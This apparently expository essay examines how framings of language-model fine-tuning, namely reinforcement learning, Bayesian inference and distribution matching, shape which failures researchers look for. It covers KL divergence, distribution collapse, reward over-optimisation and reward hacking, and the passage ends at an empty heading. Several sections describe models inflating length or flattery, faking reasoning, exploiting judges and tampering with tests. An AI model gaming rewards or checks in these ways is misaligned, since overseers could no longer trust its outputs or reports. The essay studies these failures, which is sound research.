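# How the theory used to describe fine-tuning shapes which failures researchers look for

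## Fine-tuning and the four ways of describing it

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers use it to turn the model into something people can use, such as an assistant that answers questions and declines dangerous requests. The procedure is fairly standard, but researchers variously describe it as reinforcement learning, Bayesian inference, fitting a model to a target distribution, or estimating a probability density from human choices. These descriptions share much of their mathematics but differ on what counts as success, so adopting one also means adopting its view of what to measure and what can go wrong. Determining whether this choice affected which failures researchers found between 2017 and 2026 requires examining both the mathematics and the dates of the work.

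### From pretraining to human comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If "The" has probability 0.1 as the first token, "cat" has 0.02 after "The", and "sat" has 0.05 after "The cat", then the probability that a text opens with "The cat sat" is 0.0001. To generate text, a computer draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce many different answers.

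In pretraining, developers adjust the model to raise the probability it assigns to an enormous collection of human writing. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is hard to steer. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same objective to a much smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with the kind of answers developers want.

In learning from human comparisons, human raters look at two outputs and pick the better one. Raters disagree a good deal. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates of 68% and 72% from two early projects. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to score each output so that the gap between two scores predicts the probability that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring one. Equal scores mean 50%, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of three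 points means about 95%. The developers then adjust the language model to produce outputs that score well.

They usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, which researchers call the reference model. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, give an example of what can happen without it: a model rewarded for avoiding toxic text may degenerate into producing a single nonsensical sequence that is at least not toxic. With the penalty, the quantity to maximise is

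$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where π is the model in training, π₀ the reference model, r(x) the score of output x, and β a number that sets how much extra reward it takes to justify a given departure. The last term is a measure of distance between distributions, explained below. The usual name for the whole objective is KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

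Researchers change vocabulary between these stages even though the network is the same. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) point out in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that researchers treat the model as a probability distribution during pretraining and as a "policy", a rule for choosing actions, once human preferences come in. They suspect that people who think of the model as a policy overlook tools they would have had if they thought of it as a distribution.

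There are four main framings, meaning formal descriptions of what training optimises and what counts as success:

- In reinforcement learning the model is a policy, each output is an action, and training has succeeded if the policy earns a high reward.
- In the Bayesian framing the reference model is a prior, an initial state of belief about what to write. The reward is evidence, and training should bring the model close to the prior as updated by that evidence.
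- In distribution matching a researcher first writes down the distribution of outputs that an ideal model would have, and then fits the model to it.
- In density estimation the raters' choices are data from which to recover a hidden distribution of preferences. This requires an assumption about how raters turn preferences into choices.

Researchers agree that the first two descriptions can coincide. Korbak, Perez and Buckley showed that KL-regularised reinforcement learning and a particular Bayesian update have the same ideal solution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (June 2026) reproduced the proof in an appendix "for completeness", as a known result.

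### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outputs it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over outputs drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is under P than under Q. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on which distribution comes first. Forward KL puts the target first, so it averages over the outputs the target would produce, while reverse KL puts the model first and averages over the outputs the model produces.

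Suppose there are three possible outputs, A, B and C, and the target gives A and B a probability of one half each and C zero. We can compare two bad models.

| Model | A | B | C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | infinite |
| Spreads evenly | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | infinite | 0.41 |

For the model that always outputs A, reverse KL is log 2, or 0.69, because it averages over the model's outputs and A is twice as probable under the model as under the target. B doesn't affect this average because the model never produces it. Forward KL is infinite because it averages over the target distribution, where B has probability one half, and the model gives B zero probability. For the model that spreads its outputs evenly over A, B and C, forward KL is only log 1.5, or 0.41, since the model produces A and B at two thirds of the target rate. Its reverse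 KL is infinite because a third of its outputs are C, which has zero probability under the target.

Reverse KL heavily penalizes a model for producing outputs the target rules out, but only fairly lightly for missing outputs the target includes. Forward KL does the opposite. An engineer who tracked only reverse KL would rank a model that always gives the same acceptable answer far above one that scatters its outputs across acceptable and unacceptable answers, and a colleague tracking forward KL would rank them the other way round. A model that matched the target exactly would score zero on both measures, so the choice between them would hardly matter. Real networks with finite training don't match it exactly, and the choice of direction affects which errors they make.

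The training stages differ on exactly this point. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley note, ordinary supervised training minimises a forward KL, with the training texts as the target. KL-regularised reinforcement learning is equivalent to minimising a reverse KL, with a target that the reward and the reference model define between them. (That is a different divergence from the penalty in the formula above, which measures distance from the reference model alone.)

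### Whether theory guides observation

The suspicion that a theory affects what its holders notice is much older than machine learning. The philosopher Norwood Hanson wrote in 1958 that seeing is a "theory laden" undertaking, and Thomas Kuhn made the idea famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* distinguishes three claims in Kuhn's writing about people with different concepts: they have different visual experiences, they mean different things by the words in their reports, and they attend to different things. It ranks the claim about attention as the most plausible.

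Kuhn used a pendulum as his illustration. An Aristotelian physicist, who thinks of the swinging stone as falling with difficulty towards the centre of the earth, would record its weight, the height to which someone had raised it and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo, who thought of it as moving in part of a circle, would record the radius, the angle and the time per swing. Neither would misperceive anything, but they would collect different data, and only Galileo's would reveal the regularity of the swing. This is a thought experiment, since no records of Aristotelian pendulum experiments exist.

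In a better-documented case, Arthur Worthington began studying the splashes of falling drops in 1875. He drew what he saw by the light of a flash, and he drew symmetrical splashes. When he switched to photography in 1894, the photographs showed irregular ones. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), which takes the story from the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, reports that Worthington then went back to his old drawings and found irregular splashes there too. He had recorded them but set them aside as accidents.

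The pendulum fits a weak form of the thesis, in which theory directs researchers' attention. Worthington's drawings fit a strong form, in which theory determines what counts as a result or, for a training method, as a failure. The two call for different remedies. A researcher whose attention was elsewhere will recognise the problem once a colleague points it out, but one who has the data and dismisses them as accidents needs an argument about what the data are for.

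The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the best-known objection in *Observation Reconsidered* (1984), arguing that two observers with the same perceptual equipment will generally observe the same things given the same stimulation, however much their theories differ. Visual illusions support this claim. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two equal lines look unequal even to a person who has just measured them. Paul Churchland (1988) replied that Fodor's claims about the psychology of perception were mostly irrelevant to the dispute about knowledge.

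That reply seems right for fine-tuning, because researchers mostly meet failures as numbers in a log or as sampled texts, and two people can read the same number. Brewer and Loschky (2005), in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Influences on Observation*, accept Fodor's point about illusions but report evidence that theory probably has most of its influence later, when people interpret and evaluate data. In one experiment they describe, some students had learned that dinosaurs were warm-blooded and others that they were cold-blooded. Both groups judged the same new piece of data, and each thought it more likely to be true when it fitted what they had learned. Brewer and Loschky argue that theory can help as well as hinder. Johann Galle knew where to look for Neptune because of Newtonian mechanics, but the same kind of reasoning led astronomers to report many sightings of Vulcan, a planet that does not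 exist.

A more serious objection here is that scientists correct for these effects fairly easily. Joseph Priestley believed that a certain test on gases measured phlogiston, the substance he thought burning released. Antoine Lavoisier came to believe that it measured oxygen, yet both reported the same water levels in the tube. The Stanford entry concludes that the influence of theory on attention is real but "neither inevitable nor irremediable". Any reinforcement learning researcher could quickly count the distinct answers a model gives. If this objection is right, a framing might delay a discovery by a few months but never prevent it.

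### The "dogmas" of reinforcement learning

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) cite Kuhn and make a version of his argument about their own field. They identify three habits of thought: modelling environments more carefully than agents, treating learning as a search that can stop once it finds a solution, and assuming that any goal can be expressed as maximising a reward. They concede that "dogma" sounds harsher than they intend.

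They explain fairly concretely how the formalism steers research. The field's basic object is the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an environment with states, actions and rewards, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Any researcher can name this as the standard model of an environment, but there is no agreed standard model of an agent. Questions about agents, such as where the agent ends and the environment begins, mostly fall outside the mathematical language and are "consequently not featured in our experimental work". The second habit has a similar origin. A theorem guarantees that every Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, so it seems natural to look for that policy and stop once it is found.

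A standard reward function can represent a set of preferences only if they satisfy five axioms, one of which requires that any two outcomes be comparable. This formalism therefore excludes the view that happiness and justice cannot be ranked against each other.

This position paper bases its argument on a reading of the field's definitions and benchmarks. It doesn't compare the field with a similar one that started from different mathematics, so it is hard to tell whether researchers neglected questions because of the formalism or just because the questions are difficult. The paper also lists many earlier researchers who did study agents in general terms, some of them in the 1990s. The formalism therefore seems to have influenced what researchers studied, with exceptions, which is roughly what we would expect from the Stanford entry.

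Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, offer a reason why correction might be slow. They argue that the formalism, the focus on optimal policies, the use of expected total reward as the score and the choice of benchmarks support one another. Benchmarks that reset after each episode have a clear optimal policy, so it makes sense to look for one, and that search calls for a formalism that guarantees one exists. A researcher who replaces only one of the four finds that the other three still depend on it. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, prefer the word "tenet" and want to reinterpret the commitments rather than drop them, but they agree that the language of optimisation is incomplete. In their view, it leaves out the open-ended production of variety in biological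 adaptation.

None of these three papers is mainly about language models, but the theorem about deterministic policies also applies to them. If the only aim of training is to maximise expected reward, a model that always gives its single highest-scoring output is a complete success. Korbak and colleagues, in their paper on Bayesian inference, call the same outcome "distribution collapse" and count it as a failure even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because a language model is supposed to produce a range of texts. This illustrates the strong form of the thesis, since whether the model has failed depends on the theory used to describe it, and no further measurement of the model would settle the question.

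### What could count as evidence

The simplest check is the order of events, since a framing can have led researchers to a failure only if the framing came first. If the failure came first, the framing may have helped researchers name or explain it, or made it respectable to work on, but did not lead them to it. Distribution collapse already complicates this check, because the 2022 paper that named it also listed earlier reports of repetitive or degraded text, going back to 2017, from people who were using reinforcement learning at the time. Publication dates are an imperfect guide, because people notice things well before they write them up, and many engineers never do.

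Stronger evidence for the weak form would be a failure that was present in models reinforcement learning researchers were already training, but that people working under a rival framing reported first. Even then, the causation could run the other way, because someone who already cares about variety in a model's outputs has a reason to adopt a framing in which variety matters. Other differences between the groups could also explain who reported the failure first, such as the tasks they worked on or the size of the models they could afford. It would be evidence against the weak form if researchers on both sides of the theoretical divide reported the same failure at about the same time, similar to the case of Priestley and Lavoisier.

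Disputes in which both sides accept the same equations bear on the strong form. In *The Development of the Space-Time View of Quantum Electrodynamics*, the physicist Richard Feynman (1965) argued that theories with identical predictions are still "not psychologically identical" to someone trying to get beyond them. *Diversity and Field Theory* quotes his further point that different views suggest different modifications. Someone who thinks of fine-tuning as reward maximisation will tend to repair a bad result by changing the reward, while someone who thinks of it as distribution matching may change the target or the direction of the KL divergence. If they agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a model has failed, something else must divide them. It could be the framing, but they may also have wanted different things from the model from the start and picked the description that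 suited them.

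## 2017 to 2022: reinforcement learning and the search for reward hacking

Reinforcement learning was the first of the four framings applied to language generation, and the reward model and the KL penalty both come from work that used it. Researchers who had used it to train agents in games and simulators already knew that an agent can score well without doing what its designers wanted. They called this reward hacking, and they looked for it in text too.

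### The policy gradient

Supervised fine-tuning needs an example to copy. A reward is just a number attached to a finished text, with no indication of which words to change. The policy gradient is the standard way around this. With θ standing for the adjustable parameters of the model in training, the aim is to raise the expected reward

$$J(\theta)=\sum_x \pi_\theta(x)\,r(x)$$

The gradient of J is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise J fastest. It equals the sum of r(x)∇π_θ(x) over every possible text, which is far too many terms to compute. But calculus gives ∇π = π∇log π, and this substitution turns the sum into an average over the model's own outputs:

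$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

A computer can estimate the expected gradient by sampling texts from the model and scoring them. It then makes each text more probable in proportion to its score. Engineers usually subtract a baseline from the scores first, such as the average score, to make the estimate less noisy. This doesn't change the expected gradient, because probabilities sum to one and so the average of ∇log π is zero. Texts that score above the baseline then become more probable and the rest become less probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the version that became common for language models, also limits how much the policy can change in one update.

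Reinforcement learning can eliminate a good answer because another is slightly better. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with equal probability, and their rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0. The average reward is about 0.63, so training makes A and B more likely and C less likely. Once the model has stopped giving C and gives A and B equally often, the average is 0.95. B is now below average, so training moves probability from B to A until the model stops giving B too, even though B's reward is still 0.9.

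### Where the KL penalty came from

The penalty for diverging from the reference model came from a branch of control theory, and it was used early on to fine-tune a model that generated melodies. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network to predict the next note in a corpus of 30,000 songs, then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules from a composition textbook. Instead of the policy gradient, they used variants of Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible next note. Their objective was the KL-regularised one in slightly different notation, with the original network as the reference model.

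Their main reason was that they didn't trust the reward. The rules were an incomplete account of what makes a melody pleasant, so the network had to keep what it had learned from real songs. When they trained a copy on the rules alone, its notes were about as probable under the original network as notes picked at random from the 38 available. They also wanted varied samples, and pointed out that a network trained only to maximise reward becomes deterministic.

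Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, moved the method to chatbots. Their rewards came mostly from how people responded, including the sentiment of the replies, the length of the conversation and the number of times a user typed "ha". The bots learned from a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges with no chance to try anything new. In that situation the usual algorithms overestimate the value of responses on which they have little data, so staying near known language has an extra benefit. The paper also splits the penalty into two parts:

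$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\log\pi_0(x)]+H(\pi)$$

The first part favours text to which the reference model assigns high probability. The second, H(π), is the policy's entropy, which is higher the more evenly the policy spreads its probability. They wanted the entropy term because dialogue systems tend to "collapse to an uninteresting, small number of repeated samples". So in 2019, people who thought of the model as a policy argued for the penalty partly out of concern for variety.

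Later work copied the version that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They started from GPT-2, a pretrained language model with 774 million parameters. Raters picked the best of four continuations, and the researchers then used PPO to train the policy against a reward model, keeping the KL penalty. When raters were asked to pick happy continuations, they preferred the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original 88% of the time.

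Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus. It also keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, since the reward model learned only from GPT-2's ordinary output and its scores for very different text are unreliable. Finally, it defines part of the task, because the raters judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty for coherence and relevance.

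An appendix to the same paper in effect tests the first purpose against the other two. Without any penalty, and with a sentiment classifier as the reward, the model wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. The printed samples are the same for all three prompts. In a second run, the researchers kept an entropy bonus but dropped the reference model. The samples then differed from one another and scored just as well, but they were still gibberish, so lack of variety was not the only problem. The researchers describe both sets as gibberish in their caption but don't mention that the samples in the first set are identical.

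They also wrote down the ideal solution of the penalised objective, a policy proportional to π₀(x)exp(r(x)/β). For the three answers above, with β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives all three equal probability, this policy gives A about 73% of the time and B about 27%. In 2019 they used the formula to measure how much reward PPO was failing to collect. Three years later it became the basis for describing fine-tuning as Bayesian inference.

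### Why the reward gets the blame

If training maximises expected reward and the result is bad, either the optimiser did a poor job and the score is low, or the score is high and the reward is wrong. Bad text with a high score therefore always means that the reward differs from what people wanted. This diagnosis is useful and often correct, but it is also the only one possible under this theory, because the objective has no other term that could be wrong.

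The mismatch can arise in more than one place. Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise, using 60,000 comparisons, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model was copying whole sentences from the source, in 71% of cases for Reddit and 98% for news. The researchers concluded that raters who wanted to work quickly had checked mainly for copying, since a copied sentence is usually accurate. The reward model may have predicted the raters' choices well, but those choices didn't reflect what the researchers had hoped the raters would judge. The researchers discovered this because they were already suspicious of the high scores.

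### Degenerate text, and what people called it

The early reports of degraded text that Korbak and colleagues collected cover video captioning (2017), summarisation (2018), and translation, story generation and dialogue (all 2019). Two more reports, on code generation and on removing bias, were published in 2021 by people who were by then developing distribution matching. The five earlier reports date from a time when reinforcement learning had no established rival as a description of this kind of training, so its practitioners evidently saw the degenerate text.

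The researchers mostly attributed these failures to bad rewards. In the passage Ziegler and colleagues quote, the summarisation researchers blame optimising a single metric such as ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary. In the dialogue study, a bot trained without the penalty asked a question every turn and used the maximum of 30 tokens per sentence, often repeating itself word for word. Jaques and colleagues wrote that such methods "trivially exploit the reward function". They also asked people to rate each bot's diversity on a seven-point scale. The bot trained without the penalty scored 2.20, and the comparable bot with the penalty scored 3.42. But another bot that scored fairly high, at 3.13, produced nearly random sentences, so they had good reason not to treat diversity as the goal.

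The clearest example is a side experiment in *Sequence Tutor*, in which the network was rewarded for writing chemical formulas for drug-like molecules. At one stage it produced the single-letter molecule "N" over and over, or long chains of carbon. Repeating one output is about as close to distribution collapse as a generator gets in practice, but Jaques and colleagues described the behaviour as exploiting the reward function and added penalties for short formulas and long carbon chains. This is the fix one would expect from people who think in terms of reward, and it seems to have worked well enough for their purposes.

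Degenerate text offers little support for the weak form of the thesis, that a framing directs attention, because the researchers looked in the right place and reported what was there. It offers more support for the strong form, since the case resembles the irregular splashes that Worthington recorded and then attributed to something else. Reinforcement learning did not cause all the repetition, though. In the melody experiment, 63% of the notes from the original network, trained only by prediction, belonged to excessively repeated stretches. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for repetition reduced that share to almost zero.

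### The wedding parties

One anecdote from OpenAI fits both descriptions. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2019 paper on GPT-2, told it to the pseudonymous researcher janus, who published it in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). The team had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward for positive sentiment, and its continuations ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Usually the story got there by reasonable steps, but at least once the model ended the story it was given, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. There are no published samples or measurements, so the anecdote can only illustrate how people might interpret such a result.

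The wedding stories can be described as reward hacking. The team wanted cheerful continuations of particular stories, but the reward measured only cheerfulness, and weddings scored highest. On this description, the remedy is a reward that also takes account of the prompt. The same stories can also be described as a loss of variety. Each one may be fluent and happy and score highly, so a rater who read only one might find nothing wrong. The problem appears only when someone reads the continuations of several different prompts together. On this second description, the remedy is a stronger pull towards the reference model or an explicit target for how often weddings should occur.

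A more accurate sentiment score probably wouldn't have helped. If weddings really are the happiest thing in the training data, training against a perfect judge of happiness would also have steered every story to a wedding. That favours the second reading, at least if we assume the stated reward was the real aim. Someone who says the real aim was always "a happy continuation of this story" can keep the first reading, and the outputs wouldn't refute them.

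In the 2019 project, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model learned to write what raters liked least while remaining fluent. Raters had been told to give low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model trained while the researchers slept, and by the time they woke it was writing only sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues discuss this under the heading of bugs that optimise for bad behaviour, but they do not separately address how narrow the output was.

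### Measuring over-optimisation

By 2022 many people had seen a reward climb while quality fell, but nobody had measured it carefully, because that would have required an enormous number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair marked as the better one. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

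They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with the KL penalty switched off in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, with no training of the model at all. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

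$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the weight of the penalty). The first curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The second peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times further out. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). They then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it held.

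Larger proxies gave higher peaks and slower declines. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, which surprised the researchers. One of their explanations used the Bayesian description of fine-tuning, which was then five months old, so people were already switching between framings when it suited them.

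Gao and colleagues connect the two constants with two kinds of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. If a proxy is the true score plus random noise, choosing high proxy scores partly selects for noise, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy score. With well-behaved noise, however, the true score never falls. They attribute much of the fall to optimisation pushing the text away from anything in the proxy's training data, to a point where a rule such as "longer answers are better" no longer holds.

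They also found that the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. The penalty's effect resembled that of stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings, but it suggests that the penalty protects against a bad reward mostly by limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point.

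This was a very good experiment on the gap between a reward and what it stands for, and it plotted reward hacking as a curve where earlier evidence had been anecdotal. The curve does not measure variety, though, so a policy that answered each prompt with the one text the gold model scored highest would be at the top of the chart. The paper notes that replacing people with a gold model leaves out any gap between people's choices and what they really want, which was the problem with the copied summaries. Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

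Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their theory treats the task as picking the best of many random draws using comparisons. The attainable gain then grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M, and squaring the amount of data raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, and the formula fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or to its square root. For the smallest proxy it was practically indistinguishable from plain log M (both explained about 99% of the variation), so the exact form is less certain than the general message that returns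 diminish very fast. The tests chose among or reweighted samples from a fixed model, and Aouad and colleagues leave actual policy training and human raters to future work.

### Sorting the failures in 2026

Once "reward hacking" covered most things that could go wrong, people began to want finer labels. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, trained GPT-2-sized models and compared answers to the same prompt at successive points in training. Two commercial language models acted as outside judges of helpfulness. The main labels depend on whether the reward model's score and the first judge's score went up or down. These are the counts for the most aggressive PPO run, which had 256 comparisons:

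| Reward model's score | First judge's score | Label | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 26 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 37 |
| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse | 27 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |

In the other 136 cases, at least one score did not change. A separate label, evaluator gaming, applies when the two judges' scores move in opposite directions, which happened in about 9% of cases.

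The distinctions are sensible, since an exploitable reward and a disagreement between judges call for different repairs, but the numbers are less convincing. If the two scores had fluctuated independently, about 30 cases would have fallen under each of the four labels, and a count of 37 is well within chance. "Collapse" here means that both scores fell, not that the outputs lost variety. Abahana recorded repetition and diversity of wording, and used them among the inputs to a model that predicts reward hacking before it happens, with some success. A loss of variety can therefore be a warning sign of failure in this scheme, but none of the labels defines it as a failure.

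In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to explain all reward hacking with their Proxy Compression Hypothesis. On this account, human aims have many dimensions, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, but a reward is a single number, so very different outputs get the same score. For example, a program that checks only the final answer may give full marks to both a valid proof and an invented one. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards whichever of the equally scored outputs is easiest to produce, and repeated rounds of training can leave the policy and its evaluator with the same blind spots.

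The paper derives four levels of reward hacking from this theory. A policy may inflate surface features such as length or flattery, fake the reasoning behind an answer, exploit a judge's biases, or tamper with the tests. The theory plausibly explains why such different behaviours keep appearing together, but it is so loose that it is hard to think of a failure it would rule out.

Wang and colleagues define both the evaluator and the true human objective as functions of one prompt and one output. A model that gives the same excellent answer to a prompt every time therefore loses nothing on either function, even if people wanted a choice of answers. Under these definitions, a loss of variety can't be a gap between the reward and the aim, because the aim doesn't include variety.

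## 2019 to 2022: distribution matching and properties no single output has

The researchers who developed distribution matching, most of them at Naver Labs Europe, set a goal for the whole set of outputs rather than a score for each one. They specified how probable each text should be, then trained a model to produce texts in those proportions. By this standard, a model that repeats one good text has failed, because it never produces the others.

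The original motive was to learn from small datasets, not to produce variety. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) trained an ordinary network on the data, then multiplied its probabilities by a correction for features of the whole sequence, such as whether it contained a certain pattern. The product described the data better than the network did, but it could no longer be sampled from directly. Others took up their method for turning the product back into a usable model and applied it to fine-tuning.

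### Writing down the target

The product is an energy-based model, a function P(x) that gives every text a non-negative score. The scores need not sum to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives the target distribution p(x) = P(x)/Z. Scoring a given text is easy, but computing Z requires summing over every possible text, and P gives no way to generate text token by token.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, applied the idea to GPT-2. The developer lists some features, such as "is about sports" or "mentions a woman", and states how often each should occur. Many distributions will meet these requirements, and the target is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. It is unique, and apart from some limiting cases it has the form

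$$p(x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big)$$

where φᵢ(x) is 1 if the text has feature i and 0 otherwise, and λᵢ is a weight. If every text must have a feature, the target is even simpler: keep the reference model's probabilities for texts that have it and set the rest to zero.

Suppose a model writes biographies, 10% of them about women, and the developer wants half. Multiplying the probability of every woman's biography by 9 gives each group a total score of 0.9. The scores sum to Z = 1.8, and dividing by Z gives each group half. Within each group, the biographies keep their old relative probabilities. This guards against catastrophic forgetting, in which a model picks up the new behaviour but loses the distribution it learned in pretraining. Korbak and colleagues use the term this way in their 2022 paper on reinforcement learning and distribution matching.

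### The distributional policy gradient

Training then minimises the forward KL divergence, which averages over the texts that the target would produce. The direction that reduces it fastest is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(x)$$

This is just supervised training on texts drawn from the target, which would be fine if anyone could draw them. Parshakova and her co-authors drew texts from the model instead and corrected for the difference by weighting each one:

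$$\sum_x p(x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{P(x)}{\pi_\theta(x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

So each training step samples some texts from the model, computes P(x)/π(x) for each, and makes each text more probable in proportion to that weight. Z can be left out because it is the same for every text and only changes the size of the step.

In the biography example, the weight at the start is 0.9/0.9 = 1 for a man's biography and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for a woman's, so women's biographies become more common. Once they make up half the output, both weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and equal weights on every text cancel out. If training overshoots to 80% women, the weights become about 1.1 for women and 4.5 for men, and the model moves back toward half. A fixed reward for writing about women would have kept increasing their share until it reached 100%.

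This simple version had difficulty converging, probably because the source of the samples changed at every step. Parshakova and colleagues therefore sampled from a frozen copy of the model, q, with weights P(x)/q(x), and replaced the copy only when the model in training had become better. They tested this on random strings of 30 binary digits that all contained a fixed pattern. With 500 training strings, the final network produced the pattern about 280 times as often as the network they started from. It also predicted new strings almost exactly as well as a network trained on genuine samples from the target, which were available in this artificial setting. With 20,000 training strings, the original network was already good and the method added almost nothing.

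Khalifa and colleagues had no held-out data for deciding when to replace the copy, so they estimated each model's divergence from the target instead. This did require Z, but the average of P(x)/q(x) over samples from q is an unbiased estimate of Z. That estimate improves as training goes on.

### Asking for half

A reward that scores texts one at a time cannot single out the goal that half of the texts be about women. The expected reward is an average over texts, so if the highest-scoring text about a woman scores higher than every text about a man, the best policy never produces texts about men. If the highest-scoring texts about women and about men have the same score, every split between them is equally good.

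Khalifa and colleagues tried such requirements on a GPT-2 model they had first trained on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. About 19% of the biographies on English Wikipedia are about women, but only 7.4% of those the model generated were. In one run they required half the biographies to be about women, and in another they set target shares for four kinds of profession at once.

| Feature | Wanted | Before | After |
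|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

All the shares moved in the right direction, though the science share rose only about half as far as intended. The target itself may explain part of the shortfall for women. The researchers found the weights λ by reweighting 20,000 samples from the reference model, and stopped once the squared error was below 0.01. For a single requirement, that threshold allows an error of ten percentage points, so the target could have contained as few as 40% women.

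The claim that rewards can't express such a requirement holds only without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the ideal policy is proportional to π₀(x)exp(r(x)/β), which has the same form as the target above. In the biography example, a bonus of β log 9 for each woman's biography would make exactly half of the biographies about women. But the reward does not contain the 50% target, so someone has to calculate the bonus from the reference model's existing share and recalculate it if the reference model changes.

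*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes distribution matching as "strictly more general" than reinforcement learning from human feedback. This is true of what a developer can specify directly, but less clearly true of what training can produce. Any target distribution P that gives every text some probability is also the optimal policy for the reward β log(P(x)/π₀(x)), where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning and β is the weight on the KL penalty.

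### "Paris" and the thank-you note

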